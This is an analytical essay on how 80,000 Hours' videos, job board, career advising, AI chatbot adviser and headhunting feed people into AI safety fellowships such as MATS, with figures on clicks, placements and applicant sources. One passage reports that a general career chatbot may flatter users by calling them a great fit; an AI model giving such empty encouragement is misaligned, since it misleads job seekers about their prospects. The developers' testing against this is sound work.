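80,000 Hours launched AI in Context on 9 July 2025, with Aric Floyd as host. Its first long film, which lasts 34 minutes, retells *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies build superhuman systems within a few years and may lose control of them. The team chose a story because people who didn't already know or trust 80,000 Hours might watch one. The film had nearly two million views in its first week and 5.1 million by the September 2025 review.

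In that review, 80,000 Hours listed career changes among the aims of its videos, along with making the ideas more respected and moving people to act. In the strategy it published in May 2026, it describes the website's purpose as partly to help people "take action", but the video team's purpose only as making high-quality narrative films about AI risk. These are one-line summaries, so the difference may not mean much.

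The film ends by directing viewers to 80,000 Hours. One viewer who clicked through shortly after the launch found a prominent link to careers and, from there, to jobs. Three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The viewer found 80,000 Hours' article on whether to work at such companies only later, because its link was much less obvious.

This was a poor next step for most of the audience. Someone who had just heard of AI risk was very unlikely to get a job at Anthropic that month, but could have started a free BlueDot course the same evening. Another viewer said the film left them with some dread and feeling powerless, and thought students graduating after 2027 might feel this more. They asked for practical steps in later videos, and an introductory course would have been an obvious one to offer.

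### Visits, hours and views

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Hours spent on the website | 109,000 | 120,000 | 157,000 |
| Hours spent on the podcast | 129,000 | 275,000 | 375,000 |

These are large numbers for a charity of fewer than 40 people. 80,000 Hours says the podcast's total for 2024 is equivalent to about 43 people listening day and night all year. But these figures measure attention, and it is easy to read too much into them.

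The website figures imply an average visit of about 86 seconds in 2024, down from about 113 in 2020, because visits nearly doubled while total hours rose by less than half. The technical career review takes longer than 86 seconds to read, so the average must combine many people who leave almost at once with a smaller number who stay and read. Those who stay are the ones who might apply to a fellowship.

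Hours have a different problem, because they count the same whoever spends them. A MATS mentor who plays every episode adds more to the podcast's total than a student who hears one interview and changes career. Some of the most useful visits are also very short. If a reader opens the technical list and follows the link to MATS within a minute, the visit has served its purpose but added almost nothing to the hours.

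YouTube's share of the time people spent on the podcast rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks this growth may be less valuable than the same growth elsewhere, because the YouTube audience may be less engaged. Its paid advertising had worked less well than it hoped, and it cut the ads in 2025 because they were too expensive a way to find promising people.

The view count of the first AI in Context film is consistent with almost any estimate of referrals. One commenter assumed that 1% of viewers would consider changing career, which at 5.1 million views would be about 51,000 people. If one view in 10,000 led to a MATS application, there would be 510 applicants, nearly as many people as were in MATS's whole alumni network by mid-2026. A rate of one in a million would mean five applicants. When 80,000 Hours published its review, it had not yet decided which figures it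 would use to judge the video team's work.

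## The job board

80,000 Hours' job board is a free, searchable list of openings that its staff think are especially good ways to work on pressing problems, or to prepare to do so. *Open position*, an old 80,000 Hours advert for someone to run the board, describes the board's main purpose as helping readers turn career advice into specific career moves. At the time, the board was the second most common way into the website, after the homepage, so many visitors must have seen the jobs before they read any of the arguments for taking them.

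### How an opening gets listed

80,000 Hours staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and hear about openings from experts, colleagues and members of the public. According to the board's FAQ, an opening can qualify by helping someone contribute to solving a major problem now, or by helping them build "career capital", meaning the skills, experience, knowledge, connections and credentials to contribute later. Most fellowships would qualify mainly by building career capital.

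If staff know the organisation and the type of role, they usually spend less than a minute on the details. They spend longer on unfamiliar ones and sometimes ask an outside expert. A minute is enough to recognise that MATS has opened a new round, but not to judge whether a particular mentor is any good. In 2019, staff turned down most of the openings they reviewed, publishing about 1,000 out of about 20,000.

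80,000 Hours tells users to treat a listing as a positive signal about a role and the absence of one as neutral. It says it is more likely to miss roles at new organisations, in fields it knows less well, and outside the US and UK, so an excellent new fellowship in Brazil might never appear. Sometimes, though, an absence reflects a judgement. Conor Barnes, who runs the board, once removed all the opportunities from Manifund, a funding platform, after reading news about it. He did not announce the decision, so a user who noticed the gap could not have known the reason for it.

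Each listing has tags for the problem area, experience, degree, skills, location and type of role. On 31 August 2026, the board had 909 open jobs, including two at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. Both were tagged "AI safety & policy" and specified one to nine years' experience, but neither required more than an undergraduate degree. Many of the board's tags link to articles on the main website, so job seekers can read why 80,000 Hours thinks the field matters.

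The links to the two AE Studio jobs also contain a label identifying the 80,000 Hours job board as the source of the click. An employer's software can use this label to record where an applicant came from, but only if the person applies through that link. Someone who sees a fellowship on the board and later goes directly to the programme's website will look like any other visitor.

### How the board ranks them

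Users can sort the list in four ways. "New" puts the latest listings first, and "Closing" puts the nearest deadlines first. The other two, "Recent Ranked" and "Ranked", combine a listing's age with a rating from staff:

score = 1,000 × (rating + 1) ÷ (age in working days)^k

The exponent k is 1.8 for Recent Ranked and 1.1 for Ranked. When a listing doubles in age, its score falls by a factor of about 3.5 under Recent Ranked and 2.1 under Ranked.

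Suppose staff rate a fellowship 9 and an ordinary job 1 (these ratings are made up). The fellowship has been on the board for ten working days and the job for three. Under Recent Ranked, the fellowship scores 158 and the job 277, so the job comes first. Under Ranked, the fellowship comes first, with 794 to the job's 597.

Sorting by age suits fellowships less well than ordinary jobs, which employers may fill before the deadline. If a programme takes applications for six weeks and reads them together, applying in week five is as good as applying in week one, but by week five the programme will be far down the list. Someone looking for a fellowship would do better to sort by closing date or search for the programme by name.

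In late 2025, 80,000 Hours tested alternative ranking methods and concluded that the existing one worked best, but it did not say what it had measured. If it measured clicks, the result shows that people click on the jobs the current ranking shows them first, which is weaker evidence that they find the right job.

### Courses and fellowships on the collections page

80,000 Hours has a separate collections page for what it considers the top opportunities to build career capital, including courses, fellowships and internships. A course such as BlueDot's isn't a vacancy and would look odd in a list of jobs sorted by salary or seniority. A fellowship is closer to a job, but it recruits in rounds, and people need to know about it before a round opens to prepare.

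MATS's entry on the main board illustrates the problem. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours' *ML Alignment & Theory Scholars* listed no open roles. It still described the programme's talks, workshops and research mentorship in AI alignment, and linked to an overview and to alumni's papers. The description did not mention the stipend, which might matter a good deal to someone deciding whether they could afford to leave a job. MATS also advertises on the board when it is recruiting.

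People can come across listings chosen by 80,000 Hours without visiting its website. *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, a July 2026 post, thanks Barnes and a colleague at Probably Good for sharing job listings with the board. An applicant who finds a fellowship there may have been helped by 80,000 Hours' staff but would have no reason to name them.

### After the AI focus

When 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AI, its job board changed less than its articles did. Staff explained in the announcement that adding jobs in other fields took little away from finding AI jobs, whereas an article about malaria would take time a writer could spend on AI.

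The changes were mostly to what users see first. That September, 80,000 Hours reported that Barnes had begun adding tags to highlight the most important roles. The organisations page, which had featured top employers in a range of problem areas, now focused strongly on those where people might help AGI go well, including some in biosecurity. Staff would keep adding roles in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but would spend somewhat less time searching for them and rely more on outside evaluators. They accepted that they might miss less-established organisations.

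The board remains much broader than AI safety. Barnes counted 287 biosecurity roles it posted in 2025, about half of them open to people with less than five years' experience. He also said in a Forum comment that job seekers who are unsure how soon AI will transform the world will find more variety on other boards. That advice would be more useful on the board itself.

Automation has changed how staff run the board more than the AI focus has. Over the two years to mid-2025, staff more than halved the time they needed to run it while clicks doubled. They now use language models to summarise job descriptions, and in late 2025 they released a trial version of a personal portal that recommends jobs and lets users track their applications. If enough people use the portal, 80,000 Hours could learn a lot more about what happens after someone clicks on a job.

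### What counts as a placement

80,000 Hours counts a job board placement when someone finds an opportunity on the board and gets it. The opportunity need not be a job, and the 2024 count includes volunteer projects and grants. In its later update, 80,000 Hours puts fellowships such as MATS and Horizon under "other placements", along with contract work, volunteer positions and scholarships.

A person who finds MATS on the board and gets in counts as one placement, as does a person who finds a permanent job at Google DeepMind there. Applying to MATS and being turned down doesn't count. Taking an introductory course apparently doesn't either, since it doesn't fit any of the categories. Someone who found MATS through the board, finished it, and then found a job through the board could reasonably count twice.

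Placements are a poor measure of how many people the board sends towards fellowships, because MATS accepts only about 4–7% of applicants. If the board's users were accepted at about the same rate, there would be about 14 to 25 applicants from the board for every MATS placement, and most of them would not appear in 80,000 Hours' figures.

80,000 Hours publishes a breakdown of placements by organisation for 2018 to 2024 as an image. In the text, it names several AI safety organisations where people have found jobs, including GovAI, Redwood and METR, as well as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but gives no figure for MATS.

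### Clicks and known placements

| Year | Vacancies published | Clicks on vacancies | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

From 2020 to 2024, the number of vacancies on the board tripled and the clicks on each one roughly doubled, so total clicks rose more than sixfold.

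By September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had got opportunities in 2024 that they found on the board, and 40 more in 2025. It thought the true number of placements might be up to three times as high, or as many as 426 in 2024, because news of them arrives late and many people never report back.

The job board had about 6,800 clicks for each known placement in 2024, or about 2,300 if there were really three times as many placements. A click only means that someone opened a vacancy, perhaps out of curiosity, and a serious job seeker may open dozens, so these ratios don't measure a user's chance of getting a job. If the typical user clicked on 50 vacancies in a year, 6,800 clicks would come from 136 people and 2,300 from 46. One placement for every 46 people would be pretty good for a free website, given how competitive these jobs are. But 80,000 Hours doesn't publish how many people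 clicked, so 50 is only a guess.

The ratio is more useful as a warning against treating clicks as results. Another 100,000 clicks might lead to 15 more known placements, or to none if the new visitors are less suited to the jobs.

About 240,000 of the clicks in 2024, a quarter of the total, went to AI safety and policy roles, according to 80,000 Hours. At the board's average rate, those would have led to around 35 known placements, or a little over 100 with the threefold correction, and only some of these would be fellowships. The real number of placements could easily be half or double that, since nothing suggests that clicks on AI roles lead to placements at the same rate as clicks on global health jobs. Still, given these numbers, it seems unlikely that the board supplies many hundreds of AI safety fellows a year.

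### What employers reported

For a later estimate, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about the candidates they had found through the board and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, people from the board made up around 20.8% of top candidates. The median organisation rated the board 8 out of 10 as a source of applicants, the same as in 2024, although weaker candidates had become more common.

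Asking employers is a good idea because they know whom they hired, and the count doesn't depend on busy new employees remembering to write to 80,000 Hours. The 181 were new to 80,000 Hours, but some may be people hired before 2025 whom the charity had missed, as one would expect if its earlier count really was much too low. Comparing them with the 142 for 2024 would therefore be a mistake.

The 20.8% is the most impressive figure in the survey but also the one that needs the most caution. It covers just under half of the organisations, and those that keep good records of where applicants come from may also be the ones that get the most from the board. If the other 46 had got only 10% of their top candidates from it, the average organisation's share would have been about 15%. "Top candidates" is also a looser category than hires, and an employer can have several for one post.

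Growth naturally brings more weak applicants. Reviewing their applications takes employers time, though it may take fellowships less, since MATS gives a short reasoning test before anyone reads an application closely. The applicants themselves lose more, since most of the additional ones will spend hours on applications and get nothing except perhaps some practice.

### Jobs at companies building AGI

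The longest argument about the board has been over its listings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An early version appears in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an EA Forum post whose writer had complained to 80,000 Hours' staff months before. The writer thought some of the listed jobs looked like lobbying or engineering support, that these companies were driving a race to build more capable AI, and that nobody was warning applicants. Staff disagreed because they thought a job at such a company could be the best step for some readers, even if it was not a safety job.

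In mid-2024, after a wave of safety researchers left OpenAI, another Forum member called on 80,000 Hours to remove the company from the board altogether. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI and, according to this critic, had provided nothing close to that. It had also used agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. The critic accepted that a few people might do useful work there, but thought they would need unusual skill and a good understanding of the company, neither of which a job board can select for.

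Barnes agreed with much of this, and had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first. But he said that listing a role did not mean endorsing the organisation. He had already cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. He defended the security jobs by arguing that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models. This is a good argument, and the critic mostly didn't dispute it.

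The safety jobs were harder to defend. The critic asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI were labelling ordinary product work "alignment". Barnes said he looked at the team's description, and would reconsider if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year or if its stated goal became less about safety. The critic replied that OpenAI had broken promises before, so its descriptions of its own teams were worth little. Barnes's test about published research is the better one because outsiders can check it, whereas a company can leave a team's stated goal unchanged and quietly give its members other work.

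Someone else questioned the purpose of the listings, arguing that anyone able to do important safety work at OpenAI has already heard of it, so the main effect of a listing may be to make a hesitant person feel that 80,000 Hours approves. This seems right about alignment researchers, although it is less convincing about a security engineer at a bank, who will know the company's name but may never have thought of guarding its models as a way to reduce risk.

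Commenters also disagreed about whether disclaimers could help. One thought that many readers would take any listing as an endorsement, and proposed a separate section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse. Another thought this treated readers as unsophisticated, and that 80,000 Hours should recommend the best jobs it could find while being willing to criticise employers harshly.

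80,000 Hours has moved towards the second approach. Barnes rewrote the warnings during the discussion, and by March 2026 they were blunt. On the board's Anthropic page, 80,000 Hours accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our future". It told readers to take a safety role at one only if they had a confident case for the role's impact and had checked that case with other people. On the OpenAI page, it wrote that it did "not recommend almost any roles" there. It still listed safety, policy and security jobs at both companies.

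This largely answers the complaint that nobody warned applicants. It doesn't help applicants who see only a job title and a familiar logo, and 80,000 Hours has published no evidence on how many users read the warnings.

The dispute matters for fellowships too, because some of them lead into the same companies. 80,000 Hours put Anthropic's fellowship at the top of its technical list without the caution it now attaches to Anthropic's jobs. A fellow has less at stake than an employee, since the position lasts months and is easier to leave. But someone who wants to follow the advice on the Anthropic page should probably consider it before applying for the fellowship.

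## One-on-one advising and headhunting

Anyone can browse the job board, but people have to apply to speak to one of 80,000 Hours' advisers. The calls are free because donors fund them. 80,000 Hours notes in its strategy that another website visitor costs it almost nothing, whereas a call takes up an adviser's time. It therefore chooses people according to how much more good it thinks they would do with its help. The advising team also runs the headhunting service.

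### Applying for a call

The application takes about ten minutes. Huon Porteous, who runs career services, has said that its only two substantive questions are which problems the applicant thinks are most pressing and which careers they are considering. He thinks the questions are worth answering even for people who are rejected. 80,000 Hours once rejected him, when he was organising a university group.

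80,000 Hours says in *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* that it can most help people who take an analytical approach to doing good, care about welfare over the long term, and hope to work on one of its priority problems, especially AI risk. They should also be "open to considering the possibility of rapid AI progress in the near future".

Openness is a fairly weak requirement, and someone who expects AGI in 2060 could meet it. Writing on the EA Forum, adviser Abigail Hoskin encouraged people to apply even if they disagreed with parts of the website. According to Porteous, advisers still talk to people interested in any of the organisation's top problems, including animal welfare, but set a higher bar for those who aren't mainly interested in AI.

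When 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AI in 2025, Bowerman expected little change in whom the advisers spoke to, but they have since shifted more than that towards people with more experience. In a later version of its advising page, *Talk through what's happening in AI*, 80,000 Hours says it now concentrates on people who could make a big difference soon, which "often means at least 5 years of work experience". It still invites students to apply, but a second-year undergraduate deciding whether to try SPAR is now a lower priority for advising than a senior engineer who may not need a fellowship at all.

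80,000 Hours says it is much more likely to accept advising applicants who have explored some of the material it suggests. *Resources you can engage with before applying to advising* recommends a range of material, including 80,000 Hours' own articles, the AI in Context videos, the *AI 2027* scenario and books by Toby Ord, Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. The reading may improve people's applications, or those who do it may already have been stronger applicants. Either way, a call will seldom be someone's first contact with 80,000 Hours, so it is hard to separate the effect of the call from the effect of the articles they read beforehand.

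Software does the first round of selection. 80,000 Hours developed the criteria from more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. If it is highly confident that the software's decision matches what staff would decide, it may act on that decision without anyone checking it. Staff make periodic checks, and applicants can ask for another review. In an earlier version of its page *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, 80,000 Hours described this process but also assured rejected applicants that "we read every application individually". It later removed the assurance, which was hard to reconcile with letting software reject applicants unchecked.

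### How selective advising has become

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

Applications for advising grew about tenfold in four years, while the number of advising calls grew less than fivefold and fell in the final year. 80,000 Hours says that raising its bar for accepting applicants cut the number of calls by about 20%, and that a shortage of advisers was the main limit on growth.

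The last ratio only approximates an acceptance rate, because some people have more than one call and some may be accepted but never book. 80,000 Hours has also begun to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon and offer them calls. If the total includes these calls, the chance for someone who applies through the form is lower than the ratio.

Judging by acceptance rates, an advising call is easier to get than a place at MATS, which takes about 4–7% of applicants, but apparently harder to get than a place at SPAR, which takes roughly one in five. The applicants differ, so these rates don't give any one person's odds. Still, it makes more sense for a beginner to apply for advising and SPAR together than to wait for a call before applying to SPAR.

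80,000 Hours may soon be able to advise more people. At the end of 2025 it had four advisers, who planned about 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, slightly below the 2024 pace. In May 2026 it advertised for up to three more, each expected to hold 10 to 12 conversations a week. Three new advisers at that rate would hold 1,350 to 1,620 conversations in a 45-week working year, enough to double the number of calls. The extra calls may not go to beginners, because 80,000 Hours also plans to reach more senior people and find potential founders of new organisations, according to the same advert.

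### Preparing, with and without a person

Accepted applicants choose an adviser, book a video call and fill in a preparation document. It asks how they define positive impact, which areas they want to work in and which careers appeal to them. Hoskin reported that advisees consistently named this document among the most valuable parts of advising, and suggested that people could get a lot from spending an hour on it without speaking to anyone. If she is right, some of the benefit that people credit to their adviser comes from taking time to think about their career, which rejected applicants could also do, since anyone can copy the document.

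In late 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a test version of AdvisorBot, a chatbot that helped people prepare for their calls, explore jobs and get career advice. The organisation has since opened its AI adviser to everyone, with no application. The adviser runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026). It can search the job board, remember what users have told it and email them about deadlines, which could help someone waiting for a fellowship round to open.

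A general chatbot may tell nearly everybody that they are a great fit for MATS. The developers therefore test their own chatbot on imaginary users who rightly suspect that a job is too much of a stretch, to check that it doesn't offer them empty encouragement. They admit that it still sometimes gives badly calibrated advice, and recommend discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. They say it will help people search for animal welfare jobs if asked, but will bring up AI safety if someone asks which cause to choose.

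Users gave the chatbot an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 in 911 responses, almost the same as the human advisers' 6.03 in 2024. The two ratings are hard to compare because the chatbot's rating prompt appears only after its fourth message, when users who disliked it immediately have already left, and people who have waited two weeks for a human adviser may expect more. The chatbot's main advantage is that it can help the large majority of applicants who don't get a call. One of these applicants told the developers they were disappointed to be rejected but glad to have the alternative.

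### What happens on a call

With someone early in their career, an adviser usually starts by discussing the person's current situation and what they would do by default. They then set the person's skills aside and discuss which problems the world most needs people to work on. Next, they consider which of those problems the person could help with, what the person might do in the long run, and how they could test whether it suits them. The call ends with actions for the next week, month, six months and year. If the person has already chosen a cause, the adviser may spend more of the call on how exactly their plan is supposed to help.

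If a physics PhD student is unsure whether to apply to MATS, an adviser could ask whether she is convinced by the case for AI safety, suggest a small research project to find out whether she enjoys the work, and tell her which kinds of research might suit a physicist. Advisers don't usually review CVs or cover letters or run practice interviews. Hoskin wrote that advice on getting into specific programmes wasn't the main way the advisers hoped to be useful; they were trying to help advisees help the world, "not help themselves win zero-sum competitions for roles".

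That is a sensible policy for an organisation that cares about the total amount of good work. MATS has a limited number of places, so AI safety gains if an adviser persuades a much stronger researcher to apply, but not if the adviser polishes one applicant's answers and she displaces somebody equally good. Applicants may reasonably want help with their answers as well.

When a reader of Hoskin's post suggested that 80,000 Hours hire advisers with more career experience, Hoskin agreed that experience was valuable. The current team includes Carrick Flynn, a lawyer who has worked on four continents, and Jack Rafferty, who founded and ran a charity that prevents lead poisoning. None of the five advisers' short biographies mentions an AI safety fellowship, so an advisee who wants to know what a fellowship is like might ask for an introduction to a former fellow.

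### Introductions and follow-up

80,000 Hours says its advisers made more than 1,500 introductions in one year to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators. It was holding between 1,200 and 1,400 calls a year at the time, so advisers made an average of a little over one introduction per call. Zac Kenton, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, says introductions from 80,000 Hours played a big part in his getting an internship at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

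An adviser may stay in touch afterwards. Porteous described a typical day as an hour of preparation, three hours of calls, an hour of following up with earlier advisees, and the rest on team projects and learning. Advisees can let staff recommend them for roles, and Hoskin wrote that they also got an invitation to an online group for people who had had calls. 80,000 Hours sometimes makes small grants when money is the only obstacle to a career move. People can apply for another call, ideally when something has changed, such as finishing a course of study.

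Advisees clearly like the service. 80,000 Hours says that 95% would recommend it to a friend and that 76% changed their plans to something they considered higher impact. It doesn't say how many people answered or when. It reported the same percentages when it had advised "over 5,000 people" as when it had advised over 8,000, so it may not have recalculated them. The usefulness ratings also stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 while 80,000 Hours became far more selective about whom it advised. These scores are already close to the top of the scale, so they couldn't rise much even if the service improved. A person can also find a call very useful and never apply to a fellowship, which might be the right outcome.

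### Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez

80,000 Hours publishes accounts of people who changed their plans after using its services. It long used such plan changes to measure its success. Two of these people, Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez, later became MATS mentors.

Nanda was finishing a maths degree at Cambridge and choosing between quantitative finance and a master's. He had been reading about AI risk for years but didn't know how to work on it, or whether he wanted to. According to 80,000 Hours, an adviser connected him to people doing technical safety research. Nanda says the call helped him think about the subject more concretely and made it feel like a real option. He decided to spend a year on internships rather than go into finance or start a master's. 80,000 Hours helped him find one at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and he did two more, at DeepMind and at a research centre in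 Berkeley. He worked briefly at Anthropic and then independently before joining DeepMind in 2022.

Ethan Perez came across the 80,000 Hours website as a computer science undergraduate. 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez* describes how the site's list of pressing problems led him to consider the dangers of AI and discuss with an adviser whether they should affect his career. He became interested in a proposal to make AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and took an internship at Mila. Later he considered leaving the internship and putting off a PhD to start a robotics company with a friend. After a last-minute call with an adviser, he decided to get more research experience and do the PhD. He joined Anthropic in 2022.

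80,000 Hours seems to have helped the two men in different ways. Nanda already took AI risk seriously and mostly needed introductions and a clearer idea of what the work involved. The website did much to persuade Perez initially, and his second call may have mattered more than his first because it came when he was about to leave for the start-up. If he had left, he might have returned to safety research a few years later, or not at all.

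Neither account includes a fellowship application. MATS began in late 2021, after the most important decisions in both, and internships then did much of what fellowships do now. Their connection to MATS came later, as mentors. Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers by the time Wiblin interviewed him at 26, and seven of them had gone on to major AI companies. If 80,000 Hours helped him become a researcher sooner, it also helped the field train more people, though those 50 would have no reason to mention 80,000 Hours on an application form.

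Nanda found two of his three internships without help from 80,000 Hours, as far as the account shows. He told Wiblin that his success was "mostly luck", along with creating as many chances as possible to get lucky. He might well have met safety researchers another way, so it would be a mistake to credit 80,000 Hours with all 50.

The stories also can't show how often advising works this well. 80,000 Hours picked them from thousands of cases because they turned out well, and would have published the same two whether it had helped five people this much or 500. It has no comparable page about someone who turned down a finance job on its advice, failed to get into any fellowship and regretted it, though with over 5,000 calls between 2020 and 2024, there could easily be such people. The stories do show that an introduction or a well-timed conversation can matter to someone who is already capable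 and undecided.

### How headhunting works

80,000 Hours ran an earlier headhunting service from 2018 to January 2021. It ended the service because early data suggested that advising did more good for the money, and because it was running too many programmes for its size. It started headhunting again in 2023. By then it knew many more people, AI safety organisations had more jobs to fill, and shorter AGI timelines had made it keener on work that produces results quickly.

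A hiring manager describes the person they need. Software searches the database and produces a first list, which a staff member refines and sends to the manager. The manager decides whom to contact. 80,000 Hours doesn't assess the candidates or try to talk them into the job, as a commercial headhunter might.

A headhunting search used to take two to five hours of staff time. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours introduced an automated version that needed as little as five minutes, and the organisation doubled its quarterly record to 100 searches. By the end of the year it had partly changed its approach and was focusing on searches led by people with help from AI. It had concluded that a few excellent candidate lists for top organisations were more valuable than many good ones.

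### What the searches have achieved

Between 2023 and its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made at least some difference. That is about one placement for every 20 searches. More than half of the searches took place in 2025, so some of those jobs may not have been filled when 80,000 Hours counted placements, and employers don't always report back.

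80,000 Hours describes 15 cases from 2025 as stronger. In each, an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. 80,000 Hours says these roles probably wouldn't have been filled without the search, but the evidence shows only that the organisation wouldn't have found that particular person. It might have hired its second choice instead, in which case the search was worth the difference in value between the two hires.

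Headhunting has since grown a lot. In the second quarter of 2026, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and De Santis reports that it has helped place more than 40 people since the start of 2025. Hiring managers contacted its suggestions more than 2,000 times in that quarter, according to 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, a job advert from August 2026. This shows that employers take the lists seriously, but they made about 11 contacts per search, so most contacts can't have led to a job.

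In the same advert, 80,000 Hours estimates that the person eventually hired is on its list about one time in six, and that roughly half of those hired were never in its database. By these estimates, out of every six people hired, three weren't in the database, two were in it but didn't make the list, and one was on the list. Even if the database had held all six, equally good searches would have listed only two.

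80,000 Hours calls the breadth and quality of its data the biggest constraint. For its highest-priority searches, about two-thirds of the relevant people are missing from its database. It says it also overlooks people already in the database because it doesn't know enough about their experience, strengths or interests.

### Fellows in the candidate database

Fellowships could help with both problems. The new database lead's tasks include building relationships with fellowship organisers and training programmes, and arranging for them to share data. 80,000 Hours says that much of what makes someone right for a job, such as the quality of their work and where they do well, is hard to see in a CV. A MATS research manager who has met a fellow regularly for 12 weeks will know a good deal about this. 80,000 Hours would like to use that kind of knowledge, with permission.

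The permission matters because someone who applied to do research with a mentor hasn't agreed to let a recruiter keep notes on them. 80,000 Hours wants any arrangement to be lawful and "consistent with participants' expectations". The simplest way to meet that standard would be for the fellowship to ask each person separately, after offering them a place, so that nobody feels refusing could hurt their chances.

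Advisees can already agree to be recommended for jobs, and users of the AI adviser can choose to pass on what they have told it. Addison and colleagues argue that headhunters can match someone much more easily from a detailed account of their goals than from a LinkedIn profile.

Other organisations keep similar records. The EA Forum post *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* includes BlueDot's database and participants in and applicants to GovAI's fellowships. Recruiters can use such lists to find people a fellowship turned down, which is valuable when a selective programme rejects many good applicants.

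If fellowships share their data, more people will first appear in 80,000 Hours' database after they have finished a fellowship. When one of them gets a job through the database, 80,000 Hours can fairly count the job as a placement, but 80,000 Hours had no role in that person's fellowship.

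## How many applicants name 80,000 Hours as their source

The best published figure comes from an introductory course rather than a fellowship. Of the people BlueDot Impact accepted onto its AI alignment course in March 2024, 15% had heard of the course through 80,000 Hours. MATS asked a similar question in 2023 but published the answers as a chart, with no percentages in the text. The source people name depends a great deal on how the question is worded, so figures like these need careful handling.

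### One applicant, several true answers

Attribution, or deciding which contact gets the credit, can be hard even when every contact is known. Suppose a data scientist hears an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast in January and starts to worry about AI. In the spring she takes a BlueDot course, where another participant mentions MATS. In July she has an advising call with 80,000 Hours, and the adviser persuades her that she is a good enough researcher to try. In September she sees on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, that MATS applications close on Friday, and she applies.

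| Question on the form | Her likely answer | Credit for 80,000 Hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Where did you first hear about AI safety? | The 80,000 Hours podcast | Yes |
| Where did you first hear about MATS? | BlueDot | No |
| How did you find out that applications were open? | LessWrong | No |
| What made you decide to apply? | The advising call | Yes |
| Which of these have influenced you? | All of them | Yes, shared with BlueDot and LessWrong |

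Fellowships usually ask "How did you hear about us?", which is closest to the second question. But someone filling in the form the night before the deadline may well put LessWrong because she saw the post there that week. Her answer would leave out 80,000 Hours, even though it provided two of her four contacts, probably the two that mattered most.

If credit is shared, the amount 80,000 Hours gets depends on how it is split. It gets half if each contact counts equally and a third if each organisation does.

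The usual question can also overstate 80,000 Hours' influence. A PhD student whose supervisor told her to apply to MATS might look up the deadline on its job board and then name the board as her source.

Open Philanthropy's *Nine team members share how they found their way to effective philanthropy* includes a simpler case. Luke Willey says he discovered 80,000 Hours through a YouTube advert while working in private-sector IT. The first listing he saw on its job board was for Open Philanthropy's IT lead, and he was hired. He would name 80,000 Hours in answer to almost any question about how he found the job, but few MATS applicants will have such a short history.

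Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey called it important for getting involved in effective altruism, but only about 16% said they had first heard of the movement there.

### MATS's 2023 interest form

MATS received 381 responses to the question "How did you hear about us?" on its interest form for summer 2023. Kidd (2023) published a chart of the answers in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* and said that MATS scholars generally came from the AI safety and EA communities.

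The post was a reply to critics who thought AI safety programmes were growing the field too fast and might train people who went on to make AI more capable. MATS answered, in part, that it chose carefully where to advertise. It relied mainly on word of mouth, AI safety Slack groups, the job boards of 80,000 Hours and AGI Safety Fundamentals, LessWrong and the EA Forum, because it wanted applicants motivated by reducing catastrophic risk from AI. For the same reason, it paid much less than its median scholar could have earned in an industry internship.

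The answers therefore depend partly on where MATS advertised. A large share for 80,000 Hours would show that its job board was a good place to advertise, but not that it had persuaded anyone to care about AI. 80,000 Hours could also have had a lot of influence despite a small share, since "word of mouth" could easily include hearing about MATS from a friend who had learned of it from an 80,000 Hours adviser.

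The people who filled in the interest form were also not the same group as the applicants. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that 461 people applied that summer and MATS accepted 69 for the first phase. At least 80 of the applicants can't have filled in the interest form, and some who did fill it in may never have applied. Kidd used the chart as evidence about scholars, but mentors selected heavily among the applicants, with acceptance rates from zero to 31% depending on the mentor.

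MATS was already starting to advertise more widely. For the same cohort, it posted on Twitter, and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, mentioned it on his YouTube and TikTok channels. When the source post was published, MATS had not yet seen many applicants from either Twitter or Miles's channels.

### What MATS has learned since

The 2023 answers are now mostly of historical interest. MATS received 2,210 completed applications for its summer 2026 cohort, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, nearly five times as many as in summer 2023. MATS also sponsored the podcast The Cognitive Revolution to promote the 2026 cohort.

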